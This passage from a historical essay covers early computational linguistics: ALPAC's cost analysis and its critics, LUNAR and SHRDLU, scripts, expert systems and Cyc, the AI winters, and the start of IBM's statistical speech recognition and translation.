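So post-edited machine translation cost less than staff translators but more than the other human options. The Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force figure of $36 was per 1,000 Russian words. By the committee's own conversion rate, 1,000 Russian words become 1,350 English ones, so the Research Service's price for the same text was $21.60, or 60% of the Air Force's. ALPAC therefore overstated the gap when it wrote that the Research Service could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, and later summaries often do the same by stating that machine translation cost twice as much as human translation. However, the $36 did not include overheads or equipment, so the true difference was probably larger than these two prices suggest.

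Unedited output was much cheaper to produce but slower to read. ALPAC calculated the saving per 1,000 Russian words as

saving = $21.60 − $7.63 − ($10 × 0.08 × N)

The first two figures are the prices of human and machine translation. The last term is the cost of the extra reading time for N readers, who each earn $10 an hour and lose 0.08 hours, or about five minutes. The agency saves $13.17 with one reader but loses money with 18 or more. One agency told ALPAC that it normally made 175 copies of a translation.

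The conclusion depends on two doubtful assumptions. ALPAC counted 175 copies as 175 readers, although it worried elsewhere in the report about translations that nobody read. It also took the five minutes from Carroll's raters, who had spent twice as long on machine output. Another study in the report found physicists only 21% slower with unedited output, which would put the break-even point above 60 readers. But those physicists also understood 29% less than readers of human translations, which the formula does not account for.

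The Air Force system failed more clearly on speed. Its computer could translate 7,500 words an hour, but the average document took 109 days to process, while the Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the delay came from queues, post-editing and assembling the final pages, and those last two steps also made up over 70% of the cost. Better translation programs could have reduced the editing but not the assembly.

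ALPAC also tested the kind of partnership Bar-Hillel had proposed by asking 23 translators to translate one passage and post-edit a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators produced 34% less when post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Eight of the 23 found post-editing harder than translating and eight found it easier.

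### Whether anyone needed it

ALPAC found no shortage of translators, though sponsors had often spoken of one. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. Seven government facilities said a lack of translators had limited their work, but the cause was a lack of authorised posts, not of qualified people. The government as a whole spent about $13 million a year on translation, less than it had already spent on research to automate it.

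English was already the main language of science, accounting for 76% of the papers in a sample from *Physics Abstracts*. Studies also suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. The committee concluded that there was "no emergency in the field of translation".

That holds for translation at the prices of the time. The report also describes a programme that provided free translations, for which demand was five times what it could supply. ALPAC dismissed this demand on the grounds that people always want more of anything free. But a working machine could have met a need for cheap, rough translation, and the committee's figures on unemployed translators do not measure how large that need was.

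### Two recommendations

The committee recommended funding two things. One was improving translation through better evaluation methods, faster production and machine aids for human translators. A West German armed forces agency in Mannheim had impressed the committee. Translators there underlined the technical terms in a text, and a computer printed a glossary for that text alone. In trials, translators with ordinary dictionaries took 66% longer on average than those with such a glossary, and the glossary users made a third fewer errors. The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg had a system that found earlier sentences containing the same terms. It was the forerunner of Eurodicautom, the European Community's terminology database. ALPAC thought that aids like these mostly needed good engineering.

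The committee's other recommendation was to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science that should not be judged by its immediate usefulness for translation. The committee's list of topics included parsing, meaning and statistics, so it favoured neither rule-based nor statistical methods. Some at the Academy feared that the report alone might end this research along with machine translation. Pierce therefore added a statement proposing four or five centres at a total cost of $2.5 million to $3 million a year, which was more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year.

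Hutchins mentions no such programme in his account of what followed. He also points out that most publicly funded research on language processing at the time was on machine translation, so cutting that funding removed much of the money for the science ALPAC wanted to protect.

ALPAC based its case for the science partly on the ambiguities that parsers had exposed. In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the committee recalled that ten years earlier most linguists had believed that syntax consisted of visible things such as word order, endings and words like "of" and "and", and that most ordinary sentences had only one structure. Parsers had shown that these beliefs could not both be true.

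In an appendix, *Machine Translation and Linguistics*, the committee attributed the most dramatic recent changes in linguistics to Chomsky and similar thinkers, and acknowledged that these had "little to do directly with computers". Chomsky had changed linguists' idea of a scientific theory. But the appendix adds that he and the others had worked in contact with people in computing and even in machine translation, and that only a computer could test a grammar properly. The committee thought that the poor results of programs based on older theories had also made some linguists less content with those theories. Oettinger had a personal interest here, since the parser that exposed so many ambiguities was his and Kuno's. Hutchins thinks linguists would now dispute how much their revolution owed to machine translation.

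### The critics

Harry Josselson, who ran the machine translation project at Wayne State University in Detroit, collected objections to the report in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (1971). Friedrich Krollmann, who directed the Mannheim agency that ALPAC had praised, complained that the committee had compared machine output from 1964 with the work of skilled professionals and ignored better output that was available by the time the report came out. He noted that only six of the report's 124 pages dealt with the state of machine translation, and that more than half of that was samples. Zbigniew Pankowicz, who worked at an Air Force research centre that had funded machine translation projects, accused the committee of hostility and of concealing favourable evidence.

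The timing explains some of the staleness. Pierce submitted the report in August 1965, and the Academy did not publish it until November 1966.

Hutchins objects to how ALPAC used the 1954 Georgetown demonstration. The committee printed some of the demonstration's sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal", next to the space biology samples and pointed out to readers that the older output was more readable. But the 1954 program handled only sentences its designers had chosen, while the four later systems had to translate an article they had not been prepared for, and two of them were still prototypes. ALPAC did say that the early text was simple or selected. The comparison is no evidence that ten years of research had achieved nothing, though it is good evidence that demonstrations mislead.

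Hutchins also thinks the report took too narrow a view, because it considered only what American officials and scientists needed from Russian documents. It hardly mentions commerce, industry or translation out of English. A Soviet journal made a similar point at the time, saying that the findings might suit American conditions but did not apply to the Soviet Union. Hutchins also considers the $20 million figure too high. He puts actual spending on machine translation in the United States closer to $12 million or $13 million, because much of the Air Force's share seems to have gone on computer equipment.

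ALPAC's main report calls the Research Service's translations "superior" to the Air Force's, although the committee's own statistics did not support this. Seven editors ranked five translations from each source and placed the Research Service's higher overall, but Carroll found that the difference was not statistically significant. The lowest-ranked Air Force text was also a human translator's rough draft.

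Even so, the committee was right about the main question, and Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money. Even people with reason to defend the field told ALPAC much the same. Yngve wrote to Pierce that machine translation served no useful purpose without post-editing and was probably uneconomical with it. Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration, said he would not advise his company to open a machine translation service. The Itek Corporation opened one in New York and closed it within months.

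Lehmann made the best argument for continuing the research. If a surgeon's new heart pump fails at first, he said, doctors keep experimenting rather than shelve it and go back to theory. ALPAC had agreed that research should go on "in the name of science", but it objected to funding the work as a practical project, and the projects depended on being justified as practical.

### What ended and what carried on

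According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about 20 years and convinced the public and other scientists that it was hopeless. He writes that for years it was almost shameful to be interested in it. In 1967 Nelson found projects at only a few American institutions, including Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, and suggested that the report might give the subject "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

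But funding had begun to decline before 1966. Government-funded projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown received no funding after 1963. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $1.5 million in 1959, $561,000 in 1962, a little over $2 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965. Some sponsors were therefore already withdrawing when the ALPAC report appeared. The report made their withdrawal permanent and discouraged others from taking their place. Work continued at Wayne State until 1972 and at Texas until 1975, and a few working systems stayed in service.

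The report had less effect abroad. The Soviet Union had a system in Moscow for translating American patents, groups in Grenoble and Montreal were working on machine translation when Josselson wrote, and Hutchins describes continued progress in Europe and Japan. The report still worried researchers in 1984, when Margaret King introduced a conference panel under the title "When is the next ALPAC report due?"

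### A new name for the association

The researchers' professional society, the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, was founded in June 1962. Two future members of ALPAC held posts in it from the start. Hays was vice-president and Oettinger sat on the nominating committee, according to *Professional Society Formed* (1962), a notice in the journal *Mechanical Translation*.

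The association later shortened its name to the Association for Computational Linguistics. Accounts disagree about the year, perhaps because members voted for the change twice. Donald Walker, who was president in 1968, writes in *A Society in Transition* (1982) that the shorter name was already being considered in 1962. An unofficial meeting approved it in 1963, but that vote was ruled out of order because changing the name required a constitutional amendment. Members validly approved the change on 24 July 1968, at the annual meeting in Urbana, Illinois. Josselson, the first secretary-treasurer, also gives 1968.

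The first vote came before ALPAC existed, so the committee can't have been the original reason. Many members evidently already thought of their subject as broader than translation. By 1968 they had another reason, because the Academy had told the government to support computational linguistics and advised against large-scale support for machine translation.

The association's journal was still called *Mechanical Translation and Computational Linguistics*. In 1969 members voted overwhelmingly to stop sponsoring it as soon as possible, according to Plath (1970), *Open letter from the president*. Its successor, the *American Journal of Computational Linguistics*, began in 1974.

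## Hand-built knowledge, expert systems and the AI winters

Bar-Hillel had argued that nobody could give a machine all the knowledge a translator uses. In the decade after ALPAC, several American researchers tried to supply a small part of it, enough for a single subject. Most of them left translation aside and built programs that answered questions or carried out commands in English. Grishman wrote in 1976 that researchers generally accepted that grammar alone could not identify the intended analysis of a sentence. Most of the recent work had gone into systems that combined grammar with meaning and knowledge of the situation.

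### Questions about moon rocks

William Woods's 1967 doctoral thesis at Harvard was about getting from the parse of a question to its answer. He treated the meaning of a question as a procedure that a computer could run. For "What flights go from Boston to Washington?", the procedure goes through a list of flights, checks where each one starts and ends, and prints those that match.

Woods also needed a parser, but transformational parsers were slow and context-free grammars grew too fast. As Woods (2010) recalls in *The Right Tools*, each new distinction, such as number agreement, generally doubled the size of some part of a context-free grammar.

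His alternative, the augmented transition network, is a diagram of states joined by arrows. An arrow may call for a single word, such as a verb, or for a whole phrase. If it calls for a phrase, the parser marks its place, works through a separate diagram for that kind of phrase, and returns. Diagrams like these can do exactly what context-free rules can. Woods added registers, in which the parser stores facts about what it has found so far, and conditions that test those facts.

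In "The rocks contain aluminum", the parser finds "the rocks" and records it in the registers as a plural subject. The arrow for the verb requires the verb to agree with the stored subject, and "contain" does. The arrow for an object requires a verb that can take one. One diagram thus replaces four context-free rules, one each for singular and plural subjects with and without an object. In a passive sentence, the parser can move the first noun phrase from the subject register to the object register, which recovers the deep structure without reversing a transformation. Woods found that about 50 states and 200 arrows covered quite a diverse range of English.

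The diagrams sometimes allowed a phrase to attach in more than one place. In "Does American have a flight from an East coast city to Chicago?", the words "to Chicago" could belong to "city" or to "flight". Woods's parser looked back through the possible places and chose the one that best fit its hand-written rules of meaning. These included a rule for a flight "to" somewhere but none for a city "to" somewhere, so it chose "flight".

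In the summer of 1970 Jeffrey Warner of NASA asked Woods whether he could build a system that would let scientists question the data on the moon rocks. Woods moved to the company Bolt Beranek and Newman and demonstrated the system, LUNAR, at a conference of lunar scientists in January 1971, six months after the project began. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes LUNAR as having a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of chemical analyses with 13,000 entries. A geologist could ask "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" without knowing that the table listed aluminum by the formula of its oxide and used a code for the type of rock. LUNAR parsed the question, turned it into a program for searching the table, and ran the program.

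The scientists at the conference typed in 111 questions, according to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*. LUNAR answered 78% of them correctly. It failed on 12% because of trivial errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and on 10% because of serious problems with parsing or meaning. The score excludes comparisons ("more than", "older than"), which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions about anything outside the table. It also depended partly on who was asking, since LUNAR had much more trouble with questions from non-geologists. Geologists never used LUNAR regularly.

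### "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box"

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, the subject of his 1971 thesis at MIT, went further in mixing grammar with knowledge. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a table that also held a box. The user typed orders and questions, and a screen showed the scene. SHRDLU stored the scene as a list of simple facts, such as which objects were blocks, what colour each object was and which objects supported others.

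Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, prints a dialogue of 44 exchanges, in one of which the user types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". This has the same ambiguity as the man in the park. The user may want the blue pyramid that is on the block to go into the box, or may want the blue pyramid to go onto the block that is in the box. The program settled the matter in the middle of parsing:

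1. The parser took "the blue pyramid on the block" as a possible noun phrase.
2. Before going on, the program turned this phrase into a search of the stored facts, for something that was a pyramid, was blue and stood on a block. The word "the" signals that the speaker has a particular object in mind, so the search ought to find one.
3. The search failed, because the blue pyramid was standing on the floor of the box.
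4. The program sent the parser back, and it tried the shorter phrase "the blue pyramid". One object matched.
5. The parser then read "on the block in the box" as a single phrase naming a place. The box contained one block, a blue one.
6. The order became a goal, which the program broke into smaller goals. To grasp an object, for example, it checked that the object was movable and that the hand was not already holding it. If the hand held something else, the program found an empty place on the table and put that down first.

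Once the pyramid was on the block, SHRDLU printed "OK". If the pyramid had started on a block, the search in step 3 could have succeeded, and SHRDLU would then have responded to the same order by putting the pyramid in the box. The MITRE parser built every surface tree before eliminating any, whereas SHRDLU could abandon a wrong analysis seven words into the order because it had a scene to check it against.

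SHRDLU could also use its goals to explain its actions. When the user asked why it had moved a small pyramid, it answered with the goal behind the move. If the user kept asking why, it gave larger and larger goals until it replied that the user had asked it to. Its dictionary marked some words as naming animate things, and "pick up" required an animate subject, so it could answer "no" when asked whether the table could pick up blocks. Winograd remarked that such markers would easily eliminate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Chomsky had used that sentence to separate grammar from meaning, but SHRDLU used the two together.

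The program's knowledge had odd gaps. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because there was no example in the scene. Its procedures for stacking implied the answer, but it had no way to examine them. When the user then told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed.

Winograd knew that a conversation about ordinary life would need far more knowledge. His example was "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". "It" is the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for furniture polish to use on the table. To work this out, the listener has to know what people use tools and polish for, that a broken bottle spills its contents, and that nobody mends a Coke bottle. The problem is the same as in Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen", but solving it takes a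 longer chain of facts.

The dialogue made a great impression, and some people took it as a sign that full understanding of language was close. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh reports that Winograd later said he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program had never been robust enough to work reliably, even with blocks.

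### Stories about restaurants

Roger Schank, at Stanford and then at Yale, wanted programs to understand short stories, which leave much unsaid. Suppose a story says that John went to a restaurant, ordered a steak, left a large tip and went home. A reader asked what John ate will say "steak", though the story never mentions eating.

Schank's answer was the script, a stored outline of what normally happens in a familiar situation. A restaurant script has roles (customer, waiter, cook) and a sequence of events (entering, ordering, eating, paying, leaving). A program matches the sentences of the story to events in the script and assumes that the events in between took place, so it can infer that John ate the steak he ordered. Marvin Minsky at MIT proposed a more general structure, the frame, which stores the typical features of a thing or situation as defaults that apply unless the text gives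 different ones.

Schank's programs also described verbs with a small set of basic meanings, so that different wordings of one event could have the same representation. They used almost no grammar. Hirst recounts in *Computational Linguistics* that Schank said his group had never been convinced that grammars were necessary. Instead, particular words triggered procedures that built the meaning directly. By the early 1980s it had become obvious that this approach had failed, and other researchers were writing better parsers.

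Another weakness of scripts was that somebody had to write one for every situation. Schank's group concentrated on eating in restaurants and on violence between people, and colleagues teased them for it. Gerald DeJong, a former student of Schank's, wrote a program that skimmed stories from a news agency's wire for their main points. In 1979 he reported that it understood about 10% of the stories.

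### Complete lists

All these programs chose between analyses by consulting information their developers had written down, and SHRDLU's information about its scene was complete. If a search found no blue pyramid on a block, there was none, and the program could safely reject an analysis that required one. The database that General Electric's system queried for the Army was also complete. A program reading ordinary text lacks this advantage. When a newspaper mentions a person or event missing from the program's stored facts, the most likely reason is that the person or event is news, so a failed search is only weak evidence that the parse is wrong.

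Words also have fewer meanings when the subject is small. In SHRDLU's world of toy blocks, "block" never means part of a city or an obstacle, as it can elsewhere. As the subject grows, each word gains meanings and each phrase more possible referents, and somebody has to write the rules that choose among them.

According to Hirst, the researchers tended to assume that a program that could handle a few representative examples needed only more knowledge, which would take only extra time and effort to add. How they reported results made this assumption hard to check. In *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, Tennant (1980) looked at the 38 papers on language that other people had presented at the main international AI conference in 1979. Of these, 35 did not mention evaluation, and researchers usually printed about 20 sentences that their program had analysed correctly.

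Tennant used 12 questions for PLANES, a University of Illinois system for querying an aircraft database, to show what such lists hide. PLANES handled "How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970" but not "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May", and "What types of aircraft are there" but not "What planes do you know about". It got five of the 12 right, and a reader who saw only those five could not have predicted that it would fail on the other seven. The IBM scientist Stanley Petrick, whose own transformational parser had run into limits, had written in 1976 that LUNAR was the only question-answering system whose builders had tried to measure whether it met its users' needs.

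### Translation systems that lasted

Machine translation research in these years was mostly Canadian and European, because Canada's bilingualism policy and the growth of the European Community created more work than translators could do. The systems that lasted either handled a limited range of texts or produced lower-quality translations.

A group at the University of Montreal built METEO, a system that translated weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts use a restricted vocabulary and few sentence patterns, so the grammar could cover nearly everything that forecasters wrote. METEO entered daily use in 1976 or 1977 (accounts differ) and translated millions of words a year. The group then tried aviation manuals, which also deal with a single subject, but failed on noun phrases such as "hydraulic ground test stand pressure and return line filters". Translating this into French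 requires knowing which words belong together, and Hutchins observes in *Machine Translation* that human translators who didn't know the subject would fail too. The project ended in 1981. Limiting the system to one subject had not been enough, because the texts also had to be simple.

SYSTRAN accepted almost any text and produced rougher translations. Its designer, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown project. In 1970 SYSTRAN replaced the Air Force system in Ohio whose costs and delays ALPAC had criticised, and in 1976 the European Communities installed it to translate from English into French. It was at first a "direct" system, analysing the source text only as far as it needed to choose and arrange words in one particular target language. The Russian version came to translate over 100,000 pages a year, with a claimed accuracy of more than 95%. Bar-Hillel had warned against this kind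 of translation because readers can't tell which parts are wrong. The Air Force's readers evidently accepted that, although ALPAC had assumed they wouldn't.

The Xerox Corporation got better results from SYSTRAN by restricting the English in its manuals. Its writers had to follow rules on vocabulary and sentence structure, which in effect made the language more like that of weather forecasts and almost eliminated the need for post-editing.

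Eurotra made neither compromise. The European Community wanted one system that would translate well, though not perfectly, between all its official languages, of which there were nine by the late 1980s. That meant 9 × 8 = 72 directions of translation, and a direct system would have needed a separate program for each. Eurotra used a design like Yngve's at MIT, with analysis, transfer and construction. This required only one analysis program and one construction program per language, or 18 in all, but still 72 sets of transfer rules. The more abstract the structures that analysis produces, the more alike they are across languages and the simpler the transfer rules can be, so Eurotra's linguists worked towards very abstract ones.

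All twelve member states took part in Eurotra, and the project contributed to theories of syntax, parsing and discourse, but it never produced a working prototype. Its participants readily conceded one major defect, that they had not dealt with dictionaries in theory or in practice. By the end of the 1980s many people regarded its design as obsolete, and it had effectively ended by 1992. In the same period Muriel Vasconcellos and Marjorie León built two systems for translating between Spanish and English at the Pan American Health Organization. They used well-tested techniques and had few resources, and the organisation put the systems to use. The contrast suggests that Eurotra struggled because of its ambition rather than its use of rules, and that rule-based systems could be useful when their aims were limited.

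### What it cost to write the knowledge down

Other researchers applied the same approach to professional expertise by building expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions using hand-written rules. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was the leading advocate of expert systems, and his group built Mycin to diagnose blood infections. The group then separated Mycin's reasoning component from its medical rules so that others could use it with rules on a different subject.

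A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. The best-known commercial example, XCON, seemed to support his claim. It worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

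But the rules needed upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. By DEC's own figures, the systems saved nearly $700,000 for each of these staff, so they were still well worth their cost. They would not have been for a company with smaller savings. Most companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, but they found it hard to build up the skills to run them, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

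Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, wanted to write down what everybody knows. His project, Cyc, began in the early 1980s with the backing of an American industrial consortium and took its name from "encyclopedia". Lenat estimated that putting an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge into a form a computer could reason with would take about 2,000 person-years, or 100 people working for 20 years. After that, he expected, Cyc could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

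Cyc was the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. He had objected that the facts people know are endless, but Lenat planned to store a finite number and have Cyc infer others from them. The plan failed because making so large a collection of statements consistent proved extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, and Cyc did not reach the stage at which it would learn on its own. A private company took over the project in 1994 and continued to develop and license it, and the collection has grown to 30 million rules. Large language models learned directly from text, without the hand-built foundation that Lenat thought such learning required.

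### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Many accounts of AI describe two "winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from the late 1980s into the 1990s. The story of the first begins in Britain, where in 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to the Science Research Council, which funded British research. He supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain functions, but opposed paying for a new science of machine intelligence that would unite them. British funding then collapsed, and other countries' funders began to ask harder questions. Also in 1973, the US Congress barred the Advanced Research Projects Agency from funding research without a direct relation to military needs. The agency, which became DARPA when it added "Defense" to its name, had paid for most American work on AI.

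Haigh disputes this story in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*. He accepts that these events took place but doubts that their effects were widespread. The Science Research Council had commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, and it is unclear whether the report caused a wider collapse. The American rules applied to military money, which had gone mainly to a few places such as MIT and Stanford.

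His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English books during the 1970s, and American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979.

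These figures show that people were not leaving AI in large numbers, but they do not measure research funding. People could join SIGART for its news without having a research grant or even working on AI. A few years later, the group's bulletin described part of the AI community as researchers in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Computer science was also growing fast, with American universities awarding 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. That growth would have brought in new members whatever happened to research budgets, though Haigh's comparison with the ACM as a whole partly accounts for it. He also allows that people at the leading laboratories may well have suffered, and notes that they were the ones who wrote the memoirs, which would explain why their bad years came to be seen as the whole field's.

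Tennant counted 42 papers on language at the main international AI conference in 1977 and 40 in 1979, so the subject was holding its place in AI when the winter should have been at its worst. The Office of Naval Research paid for Grishman's survey and supported Tennant's thesis. Machine translation's lean years in the United States began with ALPAC in 1966, well before Lighthill.

### The collapse of the late 1980s

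Nobody seriously disputes the later winter, which followed a surge of funding. In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, whose goals included computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for the United States to respond with "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge-based systems. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme planned to cost $1 billion. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language understanding and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster computers. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. Companies formed to sell expert-system software and special computers to run it, about one a week by one founder's recollection.

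At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale imagined that within five years the military projects would fail, the companies would close and everyone would hurriedly rename their research. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

Much of it then happened. Customers learned what expert systems cost to maintain, and the market for the software shrank. Haigh compares it with the market for relational databases, which also came out of university and industrial laboratories at about the same time and reached customers through start-ups. Those companies prospered, and one became Oracle, so hype and dependence on university ideas can't fully explain why expert systems failed. A database was useful to any firm that kept records, while an expert system needed new rules for each job and people to maintain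 them.

Government support weakened at the same time. Strategic Computing's language and vision projects had not shown that existing methods were ready, and budget cuts under President Reagan added to the pressure. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the programme's showpiece, a self-driving vehicle, and then shifted its computing research towards high-speed numerical calculation. Galanos's *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* describes a 1989 continuation plan that replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" in its list of goals, but the plan never went ahead.

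The decline was long but not universal. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher won the ACM's Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, between 1995 and 2010. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the United States, the ACM's 1991 model curriculum made AI one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover, just as funding was falling.

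Language research shifted toward statistics more than it shrank. Speech recognition, which relied on statistics and had long been separate from the rest of language processing, was one of the successes of Strategic Computing. In the early 1990s computational linguistics separated from AI. Within a few years the share of its papers on hand-built theories of meaning and on dialogue planning fell sharply, while the share on statistical parsing and text classification rose. The collapse probably helped this shift by discrediting the claim that expert-written knowledge was ready for practical use. But it cannot have started the shift, since IBM's researchers had been using statistics for speech since the 1970s and turned to translation in 1987, before the worst of the winter.

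The winter also made the name "artificial intelligence" less closely tied to rule-based work. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones, which many people developed under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Neural network researchers, who had lost most of their support after 1969, had their own reasons to avoid the AI label, and in 1988 DARPA itself described neural networks as distinct from AI. Galanos objects to the word "winter" because it suggests that work stopped, when much of it had only changed its name. The objection is fair for learning methods, but "winter" describes well enough what happened to the companies that sold hand-written rules and the laboratories that depended on Strategic Computing.

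### Where people still write grammars

In 2025 and 2026, hand-written grammars are most useful where people can decide in advance what a language contains. Programming languages are the clearest case, because their designers write the grammar, usually a context-free one, and a program that does not fit it is an error by definition. Developers also use such grammars to control neural language models. When a model writes a database query, the software can work out at each step which continuations the grammar allows and block all the others. This ensures that the query has a valid form, while the model still chooses its content.

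The uses are narrower for human languages. Apertium, a free translation system, relies on hand-written dictionaries and rules. It suits closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, where most sentences need little rearranging. Linguists who want an explicit analysis of English can use the English Resource Grammar, one of the few broad grammars that are freely available.

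## How statistical translation learned from examples

Statistical translation came out of speech recognition. John Pierce attacked that field in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, three years after his committee's report on machine translation. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, making the work "an experience, not an experiment", according to the extracts in *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010).

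Pierce also made an argument about language much like Bar-Hillel's. People don't hear every word distinctly, and they fill in the rest from what they know. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition*, summarises Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that no machine could type out general speech unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He was a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, which stopped its work on speech recognition for some years. Most other American researchers either avoided the field or, as Liberman recalls, kept to small problems such as recognising isolated words from a short list.

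### Harpy

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, was more hopeful. In 1971 it began a five-year programme and set goals for it. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, and misunderstand less than 10% of it. Harpy, which Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in September 1976, met the goals. It handled requests for documents with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, got the meaning wrong 5% of the time, and ran about ten times faster than the plan required, according to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

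Harpy combined parts of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems. Hearsay-I had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and checked guesses about the sentence. Over a range of tasks, it got 69% of sentences wrong. Dragon put this knowledge into one finite-state network, in which each path was a possible pronunciation of an acceptable sentence and each step had a probability. It got 51% wrong but took five to ten times as long as Hearsay-I. Bruce Lowerre, whose thesis was *The Harpy speech recognition system*, kept Dragon's network but removed the probabilities of moving between states. To save time, Harpy also dropped every path that fell too far behind the best one.

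The programme's most successful system relied on a hand-written grammar and could recognise only sentences that the grammar allowed. This worked because the grammar allowed so few. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives the ARPA test language a perplexity of about 2, which means that predicting each word was roughly as hard as choosing between two equally likely words. (He remembers the subject as naval ships, not documents.) He also calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the ARPA systems, which Reddy's figures do not support, but Dragon was the only one that used the same approach as his own group.

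### The noisy channel

Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell University, took charge of IBM's new speech group in 1972. IBM had started the group partly because it feared that customers would run out of uses for faster computers. At first the group used sentences generated by an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". In about 1978 it moved on to sentences from IBM's office correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

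Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that passes through a noisy channel. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, and the recogniser receives only a sound signal A. It needs the words that are most probable given the signal. By Bayes' theorem,

P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W) / P(A)

The signal is the same for every candidate W, so the recogniser can ignore P(A) and look for the W that maximises P(W) × P(A | W). P(W) measures how likely people are to use those words, and P(A | W) measures how well the words fit the sounds. "Write two letters" and "right to letters" fit the same sounds equally well, so the recogniser has to use P(W) to choose between them.

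The group needed a source for P(W). Stanley Petrick, the builder of the transformational parser, had joined it for a time and promised to "just make a little grammar". He never did. John Cocke, who had devised the table method of parsing, suggested trigrams, which predict each word from the previous two. To deal with trigrams that never occurred in its text, the group mixed three frequencies:

P(w3 | w1 w2) = λ3 f(w3 | w1 w2) + λ2 f(w3 | w2) + λ1 f(w3)

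Each f is a fraction calculated from counts, and the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the trigram never occurred, but w3 follows 2% of the occurrences of w2 and makes up 0.1% of all words, the probability is 0 + 0.006 + 0.0001, or 0.0061.

The resulting system, Tangora, ran at close to the speed of speech by 1984. Its users had to pause between words, and IBM had to train it separately on each user's voice. Pierce had been right that speech recognition requires knowledge of the language as well as the sounds, but for dictated office letters, a table of word sequences was a usable substitute for a native speaker's knowledge.

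### From French to English

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. For a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e)

The formula is based on the fiction that the French speaker thought of an English sentence and it came out in French, much as Weaver had looked at a Russian article and seen English in code. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), concede that this is "fanciful at best" as an account of what translators do, but they wanted the formula because it splits the problem into two factors. The language model, P(e), gives higher scores to good English, and the translation model, P(f | e), gives higher scores to English that accounts for the French words.

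Here is how the factors might score three candidates for "la maison bleue". The numbers are invented:

| e | P(e) | P(f \| e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the blue house | 2 × 10^-8 | 10^-2 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| the house blue | 10^-11 | 10^-2 | 10^-13 |
| the white house | 5 × 10^-7 | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-13 |

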